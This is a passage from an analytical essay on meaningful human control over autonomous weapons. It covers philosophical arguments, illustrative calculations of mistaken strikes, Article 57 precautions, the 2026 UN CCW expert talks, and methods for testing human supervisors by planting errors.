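Devitt acknowledges, however, that a wealth of evidence shows care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations go deep enough to cover what happens. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to functions simple enough to plan for, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. This reply is fair for a counter-missile system but weaker for a weapon searching among civilians, where the surroundings can be as unpredictable as an illness even if the machine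 follows its instructions.

A machine that keeps strictly to its directive may carry out an order that has become wrong. A machine allowed to depart from the order can avoid this, but its commander is less able to predict what it will do.

### Extending the user's will

The philosopher Nathan Wood defends weapons that nobody can supervise or recall. Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that machines carry out processes and do not make choices, so what matters is whether the outcome results from a person's choices in a way that person could foresee. If it does, the weapon extends its user's will, as a thermostat does when it keeps an office at the temperature someone set that morning.

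Users can narrow the possible results before they activate a weapon. A weapon carrying one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Users can choose a time and place with few civilians. They can also require matching readings from several sensors before an attack, or load a list of markings that identify objects the weapon must never strike.

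Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A responsible user would keep it away from building sites, or release it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. If it still hits a bulldozer, Wood thinks the user was in control and took a known risk, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing.

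He contrasts such weapons with targeting aids. An analyst who defers to a computer's list of targets approves every strike but leaves the judgement to the computer, whereas the person who releases the anti-tank weapon has to think about the whole attack in advance. The experiments on automation bias give some support to this contrast, although planners may also use computer advice when they set a weapon's limits.

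Wood's idea of control is very broad, however. He holds that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is using it negligently and criminally. This has the advantage of keeping the shooter responsible. But if reckless firing counts as meaningful control, then showing that a weapon is under such control does little to show that its use is acceptable. Elsewhere Wood sets a better and more demanding test, which requires users to be competent and to foresee the outcomes reasonably well.

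The grenade comparison also depends on time. A grenade explodes within seconds, so what the soldier knows about the building when he throws it is still nearly as accurate when it explodes. Wood accepts that precautions must increase as the gap between release and impact grows, and he rules out weapons that keep learning in the field. He does not specify a gap at which no precaution would be enough.

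### Certifying the weapon

Operators may not be able to catch a weapon's mistakes in time, but testing could show beforehand how often it makes them. The engineer Missy Cummings, who co-authored the drone and Tomahawk experiments, has proposed "meaningful human certification" as an alternative to meaningful human control. In her view, the important human judgement is whether a weapon has performed well enough in rigorous tests under conditions like those in which commanders will use it.

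A fictional case that Trabucco sets out for the Modern War Institute shows why design decisions matter. A drone finds enemy forces in a vehicle that will enter a residential area in 15 seconds, and asks its operators for permission to strike. They are still thinking with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone fires, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco argues that we should ask about the designers and the planner who let the drone strike in remote areas, as well as the operators. Somebody had decided, perhaps years earlier, that the drone could fire if nobody answered. A reviewer could have found and rejected that rule before anyone used the weapon.

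Certification is most convincing for weapons with a narrow task. Schraagen (2024) argues that machines only ever have "bounded autonomy" and these bounds make meaningful human control possible. Bounds also make testing possible, since an evaluator can test a missile-defence gun against most kinds of missile but cannot reproduce everything that might happen in a town.

Even a narrow task takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a weapon mistakes fewer than one civilian object in 10,000 for a missile, testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a single mistake. Simulation can supply that many trials, but they are useful only if they resemble war, and an enemy will try to create conditions that the tests didn't cover. Devitt imagines a sensor that reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck when it is pointed at cardboard cut-outs of wheels. The percentage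 measures how well the object fits the software's model, which may not match what is there.

Test results also have to reach the people who use the weapon, and they did not reach the Patriot crews in 2003. Certification can catch many failures, but a commander still has to judge whether current conditions match those tested.

### What the commander could not know

The basic objection to all these proposals is that an order contains only what its author knew or foresaw. By the time a searching weapon finds a vehicle, the crew may have surrendered or picked up wounded civilians. Unless someone is watching and can stop the weapon, nobody can carry out the legal duty to call off a mistaken attack.

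The commander's knowledge is also general from the start. The Dutch advisers accept that the users of a Harpy know the type of target, the area and the period, but not which radars it will attack. Proportionality is hard to judge from this, because it depends on what surrounds a particular radar at a particular moment. A commander can estimate the average danger to civilians across a region, but a region where that average is acceptable may still contain a radar on the roof of a clinic.

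Defenders reply that a shell in flight cannot respond to new facts either. That is true, but the difference in degree is very large. A shell lands within a minute or two where someone aimed it, while a searching weapon may strike hours after activation, at a point nobody chose.

This difference supports Amoroso and Tamburrini's condition for level 5, that limits on area and time must be tight enough to trace every targeting decision to a person. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they justify their strict default by uncertainty about how autonomous weapons will behave. Any exception would still have to ensure that failures are caught, someone remains accountable and a moral agent stays in charge.

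The tracing test can apply to ordinary weapons too, so it need not hold autonomous weapons to a special standard, as critics could say it does. *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* (2021) favours general criteria that do not depend on the details of each weapon, partly because these treat the ethics of autonomous weapons as continuous with that of other weapons. Under the tracing test, the difference is that a soldier who fires a shell at a building has decided to hit that building, while a commander who sends a weapon to search a province has made no decision about the truck it hits.

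### Thirty seconds at sea, nine hours over roads

How tight the limits must be depends on which of them most restricts what the weapon can attack. An uncrewed aircraft might carry 20 small missiles and attack different kinds of target depending on the description its operators load. On a short patrol, it is active for 30 seconds over 100 square kilometres of open sea, attacks only incoming missiles and may fire up to four times. On a long patrol, it is active for nine hours over 1,000 square kilometres of land with roads, attacks military vehicles and may fire up to 20 times.

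Suppose that each 100 square kilometres of sea contains 0.2 civilian boats or aircraft on average, and that one more arrives every hour. On land, there are 20 civilian vehicles in the same area, and 100 more arrive every hour. The weapon judges each object once. It mistakes one civilian object in 10,000 for a missile, or one in 100 for a military target such as a vehicle. All these figures are invented. Then:

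*mistaken selections = (civilian objects present at activation + civilian objects that arrive later) × chance of mistaking each one*

A million short patrols produce about 21 mistaken attacks. On the long patrol, the weapon encounters 9,200 civilian vehicles and selects 92 of them. If ten military vehicles also pass and the weapon recognises them all, about nine in ten of the vehicles it selects are civilian, so about 18 of its 20 shots are mistakes. Each row of the table changes one condition to its value on the other patrol and keeps the others the same.

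| Condition changed | Mistaken attacks per million short patrols | Mistaken attacks per long patrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 18 |
| Duration | 920 | 2.1 |
| Size of area | 210 | 9.2 |
| Surroundings (sea or roads) | 2,100 | 0.9 |
| Target type | 2,100 | 0.9 |
| Limit on engagements | 21 | 3.6 |

The surroundings and the target type matter most here. Changing either one makes the short patrol 100 times more dangerous. Duration matters less. Extending the short patrol from 30 seconds to nine hours makes it 1,080 times as long but only 44 times more dangerous, because a weapon can attack whatever is already there when it starts. Cutting the long patrol to 30 seconds still leaves about two mistaken attacks, because 200 civilian vehicles are on the roads at activation.

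The limit on engagements works differently from the others. It is a good safeguard against a disaster but does little to make each attack more accurate. On the short patrol it makes almost no difference, because the weapon almost never makes even one mistake. On the long patrol it reduces the number of mistaken attacks from 18 to 3.6, but nine shots in ten still hit civilians.

A limit on target type fails if the weapon misidentifies the target, as happened in the air defence accidents. Using the weapon only in an empty stretch of sea protects people even when the software fails, which is a reason to rely first on limits on where the weapon is used.

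The table leaves out changes to the targets themselves, for which duration is the most important limit. Suppose a military target changes in an important way once every six hours on average, for example because a truck starts carrying prisoners. The chance that this has happened is about 0.1% after 30 seconds and 78% after nine hours. Reducing the area or the number of engagements allowed does not make the commander's information about that truck more up to date. Changing the target type can help, because some targets, such as missiles in flight, cannot surrender or start carrying people.

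The short patrol would probably pass Amoroso and Tamburrini's test, but partly because it hardly replaces a decision during the engagement. To activate a weapon for the right 30 seconds, someone must already know that missiles are coming, so the order is close to being a decision about that attack. A Phalanx left in automatic mode for a whole watch is different, even if it fires for only a few seconds, because the captain gave the order without knowing of any particular missile.

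Limits set before activation can make a weapon's behaviour more predictable and identify a person who is responsible for using it, but they cannot account for facts that nobody foresaw. A directive can require the weapon to hold fire if it detects a civilian transponder or a red cross, but only because someone anticipated those signs. It would not protect prisoners in a truck that looks like any other military truck.

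Commanders can reduce this weakness by making their orders expire. If the nine hours were divided into 18 half-hour activations, each needing a new order, the information behind any strike would be at most half an hour old. Under the same assumption, the chance that the target had changed in that time would be no more than 8%. But the commander would have to check new information, such as a recent image, before each order, and the weapon would have to be within communication range. If it lost contact, it would have to stop attacking when the half-hour ran out, even if its software calculated that continuing would serve the mission.

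## How much control do law and policy require, and can it be tested?

No treaty specifies how much control a person must have over an engagement. The nearest rules are the duties of precaution in Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I.

### Precautions with seconds to act

Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take all feasible precautions when they choose weapons and methods. They must not launch an attack if they expect excessive civilian harm. If it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack. Throughout military operations they must also take "constant care" to spare civilians.

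When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it took "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Many other states use almost the same words. On that reading, compliance depends more on what people did before an engagement when the engagement itself is short. A sailor with 3.9 seconds for each missile does not have to radio every aircraft in the area, but the captain who ordered automatic mode had more time and could have checked civil flight schedules and tested the ship's identification friend or foe system first.

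The duty also covers the choice of weapon. A commander who chooses a weapon that nobody can stop over an equally effective one that allows a veto can hardly argue later that cancelling the attack was not feasible. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions", which is a slightly less demanding standard according to the ICRC's commentary.

The duty to cancel an attack when it "becomes apparent" that it is unlawful is hard to apply if nobody is watching the weapon. If a searching drone finds a truck full of prisoners, nobody learns that the attack is unlawful, so arguably the duty never arises. Delegates discussed this problem in Geneva during the last week of expert talks on autonomous weapons (31 August to 4 September 2026). According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of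 the debate, Norway argued that constant care requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. A decision before activation may therefore be enough in some cases but not in all. Israel objected that the law of war does not require a human determination for each use, and wanted the text to focus on whether the outcome is lawful.

Israel's view is hard to square with Article 57, which regulates how people attack as well as the result. A commander who never verifies a target breaches the duty even if, by luck, the attack hits only soldiers. (Israel, like the United States and Turkey, has not joined the protocol, but customary law contains similar duties.)

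Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore called this impossible for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person probably cannot intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that the wording would not demand constant control. If the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that point.

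Norway's reply shows that the proposal is compatible with autonomy, but it does not give Singapore's crew any more time. A state in Singapore's position would have to argue that reassessment was not feasible, or stop using the weapon in that way. That argument is good for a gun firing at missiles over an empty sea, but much weaker if airliners are passing overhead.

### From the December draft to the September report

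The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Between 2024 and 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, held 30 days of formal meetings on elements of a possible agreement about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December, made "context-appropriate human judgement and control" its central requirement. It listed five measures that states should take:

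- People assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- Users limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, so that they can anticipate and control the effects.
- The system cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the system in a timely manner, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
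- The system operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

Other paragraphs covered realistic simulations, training, understandable displays, and steps to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible".

These measures address most of the factors that affect control, but loosely. Because of the "and/or" in the fourth measure, a weapon that destroys itself after nine hours could satisfy it even if nobody could stop the weapon before then. The limit on engagements applies to each weapon rather than to its supervisor, so a person supervising ten weapons, each limited to four engagements, could still face forty engagements.

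The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By then the phrase "human judgement and control" had become "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest continuous human control while the weapon operates. Pakistan feared that the new phrase could suggest a machine controlling itself. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a military needs, and that the essential point is for people to make the legal judgements. Shortly before the adoption, according to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said for the record that the new phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control.

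Delegates also disagreed over the limit on engagements. It was still in the draft at the start of the final week, but the Chair's later suggestions left it out. Those who supported removing it considered the limit part of the "scale of the operation". Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC were among those who wanted it back. Norway described a cap on engagements, after which someone must authorise the weapon again, as a very practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intent.

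According to Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the group also repeatedly considered requiring weapons to be "adequately predictable" but failed to agree. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation asked colleagues to restore the word "realistic" before "simulations".

The definition became broader in one respect. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the adopted report covers any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by its operator. Before the adoption, In den Bosch explained that coverage depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The Phalanx can fire at aircraft, helicopters and small boats, so it seems to fall within the definition even while it is shooting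 at missiles.

He also distinguished a specific group of targets from a class of targets. People who pick out a particular formation have chosen the targets themselves. If they name only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. Amoroso and Tamburrini made much the same distinction between a salvo fired at a particular line of tanks and a Brimstone missile searching a marked area.

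The December draft sets no minimum decision time and no maximum number of engagements per supervisor. During the final week, the ICRC pointed out that the measures under discussion contained no specific thresholds, such as for the size of the area or the length of an operation. The summary of the adopted report that In den Bosch gives in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* mentions no thresholds either.

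Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been cut. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also says that the report does not fully reflect the progress states had made, but that it is a sufficient basis for negotiations.

On 21 November 2026 the CCW's review conference gave experts two years to draw up international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

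### Bans, limits or existing law

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes limits on autonomous weapons and a ban on those that people trigger by being present or that have a target profile representing people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which the weapons it would ban would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

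The ICRC would limit the objects that autonomous weapons may attack to those that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be back in ordinary service by the time the weapon strikes. A warship is much less likely to stop being a lawful target in that time, so the limit reduces the risk of attacking on outdated information without requiring anyone to watch the weapon.

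Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots want a treaty that prohibits weapons that operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states to keep the measures on control and to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) called for a binding instrument in which the requirements on testing, training and automation bias would also be legal obligations.

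The prohibition on weapons that target people would be easier to apply than the prohibition on weapons that lack meaningful human control. Inspectors could often tell from a weapon's target profile whether it is meant for people. To decide whether a weapon lacks meaningful control, they would need to know how much control is enough, and states have not agreed on that.

According to ThePrint, Russia, the United States and other states oppose new binding instruments because they consider existing law sufficient. Russia told the preparatory meeting for the review conference that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does to civilians. It accepted that human control is important for compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide the form and methods of that control.

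Reasonable arguments support this position. The law of war already applies to every weapon, and a detailed rule that suits today's technology might prohibit a safer weapon later. But if each state chooses its own form of control, an army could choose a signature on the morning's mission order, and other states would have little basis for calling that inadequate.

### The American directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". The directive does not define "appropriate", but American officials have said that the right level varies with the weapon and the circumstances.

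Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before the military fields them. The 2023 version of the directive exempts several categories from this review, including weapons that defend crewed ships, other crewed platforms or occupied bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks". To qualify, these weapons must engage objects, not people, and an operator must supervise them. The Phalanx in its normal role fits this description closely. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements, including the one on human judgement.

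The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but operators are least able to do this during time-critical and saturation attacks. In the earlier example, when eight missiles arrived together, the veto had a 0.5% chance of preventing a mistake. A limit on how often the system misidentifies aircraft would therefore be a more useful condition than supervision.

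### Does "appropriate" exclude anything?

Flexible wording such as "context-appropriate" lets one rule cover both a gun that must fire within seconds and a drone that searches for hours. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, In den Bosch asked states in 2025 whether the term implied that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. He also asked which factors should determine how much control is necessary, and when.

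By September 2026 many delegations accepted indirect control, but they still disagreed about the measures needed to support it. Canada did not regard these measures as existing obligations, or think that states must take them together. Israel wanted them to apply only "where appropriate". Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional. The ICRC maintained that every measure was necessary, though the details would vary.

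If the measures are optional, a government can justify almost any level of control. It could call two seconds of supervision appropriate because the missile was fast, and a nine-hour search over busy roads appropriate because the enemy was hard to find. Critics could disagree but would have no agreed figure to cite. The wording would still have some value because the government would have to give reasons. The December draft also prohibits, in any context, the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

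A fixed minimum would leave governments less discretion. For example, states could agree that a veto counts as human control only if the supervisor has at least 15 seconds for each engagement and no more than two engagements at once. States have accepted numerical limits under the same convention before. Its 1996 amended protocol on mines requires that no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and that no more than one in 1,000 still work after 120 days.

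The comparison has limits. A manufacturer can design a mine to meet a time limit, but the time a ship's crew has depends partly on the enemy. The quality of the display may also determine whether fifteen seconds is ample or useless. The rule would also have to specify whether a salvo counts as one engagement or several.

Missile defences would often fall below the minimum level of control, and few states would give them up. They would therefore need a separate exception, as under Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal for default levels of control. The exception might require that the targets have no people aboard, that the crew has checked the airspace for other aircraft, and that the system's error rate has been tested.

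A minimum review time is better for identifying weak supervision than for confirming good supervision, because a person can look at a screen for 15 seconds and still miss a mistake. States could instead set a minimum standard for results, such as the share of errors that supervisors catch. This would be fairer across different displays and weapons, but someone would have to measure the results.

### Planting errors

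In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) makes a similar demand of automated decisions outside war. A British parliamentary committee had concluded that having a human in the loop is not enough. Crick adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act in the time available, and that claims of meaningful oversight need evidence.

For a supervised weapon, planting errors would give the most direct evidence of human control. During an exercise, evaluators could feed the system a track that it will misclassify, such as an airliner with a faulty transponder, and see whether the supervisor stops the engagement. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of guns or knives to X-rays of passengers' bags.

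Evaluators should count a veto as successful only if the weapon stops in time. When an officer on the USS Gettysburg ordered a cease-fire, one of two missiles had already destroyed a jet and the other had missed. Evaluators also need to include real threats and count how many the supervisor wrongly vetoes, because otherwise a supervisor who vetoed every engagement would get a perfect score.

Decision time needs to be recorded separately for each engagement, because an average can hide hurried decisions. If a supervisor spends 60 seconds on one track and two seconds on each of seven others, the average is more than nine seconds. A rule based on averages would miss the seven engagements that nobody had time to examine.

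Evaluators can use logs to find out why a veto failed. The logs should record when a track appeared, when the supervisor opened it, what other data the supervisor consulted, when the veto order went out and when the weapon responded. A supervisor who opened the track too late may need fewer engagements to oversee, while one who looked at it and missed the mistake may need a better display or more training. If the order went out in time and the weapon kept firing, the fault is in the equipment. Evaluators also need to plant errors in tests, because logs cannot show whether the supervisor was thinking.

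Crews in an exercise may be unusually alert, especially if errors are common. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for objects. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A test with many planted errors could therefore make supervisors look much better at catching errors than they would be on an ordinary watch.

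### What a perfect score is worth

Suppose a crew catches all 59 errors that evaluators plant. A crew that catches only 95% of errors in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of doing this. The evaluators can therefore be 95% confident only that the true catch rate is at least about 95%. If the crew catches every one of *n* independent errors, the lower limit at that confidence is:

*lowest catch rate = 0.05^(1/n)*

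The table gives the number of planted errors that evaluators need to support different claims with 95% confidence.

| Claimed catch rate | Errors needed if the crew misses none | Errors needed if the crew misses one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

Keeping errors rare makes the test long. In the earlier wartime example, 5 tracks in 1,000 were errors. At that rate, 59 errors would require 11,800 simulated tracks, or 1,475 salvos of eight. If each salvo took ten minutes to run and reset, the test would last about 246 hours. Planting an error in every tenth track would cut this to about 12 hours, but the crew would soon learn to expect errors.

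The result would also apply only to similar conditions. Testing a crew separately with one, two, four and eight tracks at once would take 236 planted errors. A navy could divide the test among 59 crews, with one error each, but a perfect score would then reflect the crews' average performance, and one of them could still be poor. If all the errors were airliners with faulty transponders, the result would be little guide to how crews would handle a damaged friendly fighter or a false radar echo.

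Evaluators could make their tests more varied and easier to compare by drawing on a common set of situations. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lopez Conte, UNIDIR, 2026) catalogues realistic settings in which armed forces might use such weapons. Evaluators would still need to plant errors and add time limits to use these scenarios to test supervisors.

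Disproving a claim of control takes much less testing than proving one. If a crew misses the first five planted errors, evaluators can be 95% confident that it catches fewer than about 45% of such errors. In the earlier model, a sailor facing four missiles at once caught 6% of mistakes and would miss the first five about 73% of the time. One afternoon in a simulator could therefore expose many vetoes that don't work in practice.

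The December draft leaves this kind of checking to governments. It provides for national legal reviews, a voluntary exchange of practices and internal investigations of incidents. Turkey insisted before the September adoption that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. A state could publish its test method, the number of planted errors and the share its crews caught without revealing its code or data.

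Even those results could be sensitive, because an enemy might learn from them how many missiles it takes to overwhelm a crew. Governments could let a few trusted foreign observers watch the tests while keeping the detailed figures secret. The observers would need to choose the crews and the day themselves, since a navy that picked its best crew and warned it in advance could get a high score that was unrepresentative of the rest of the fleet.
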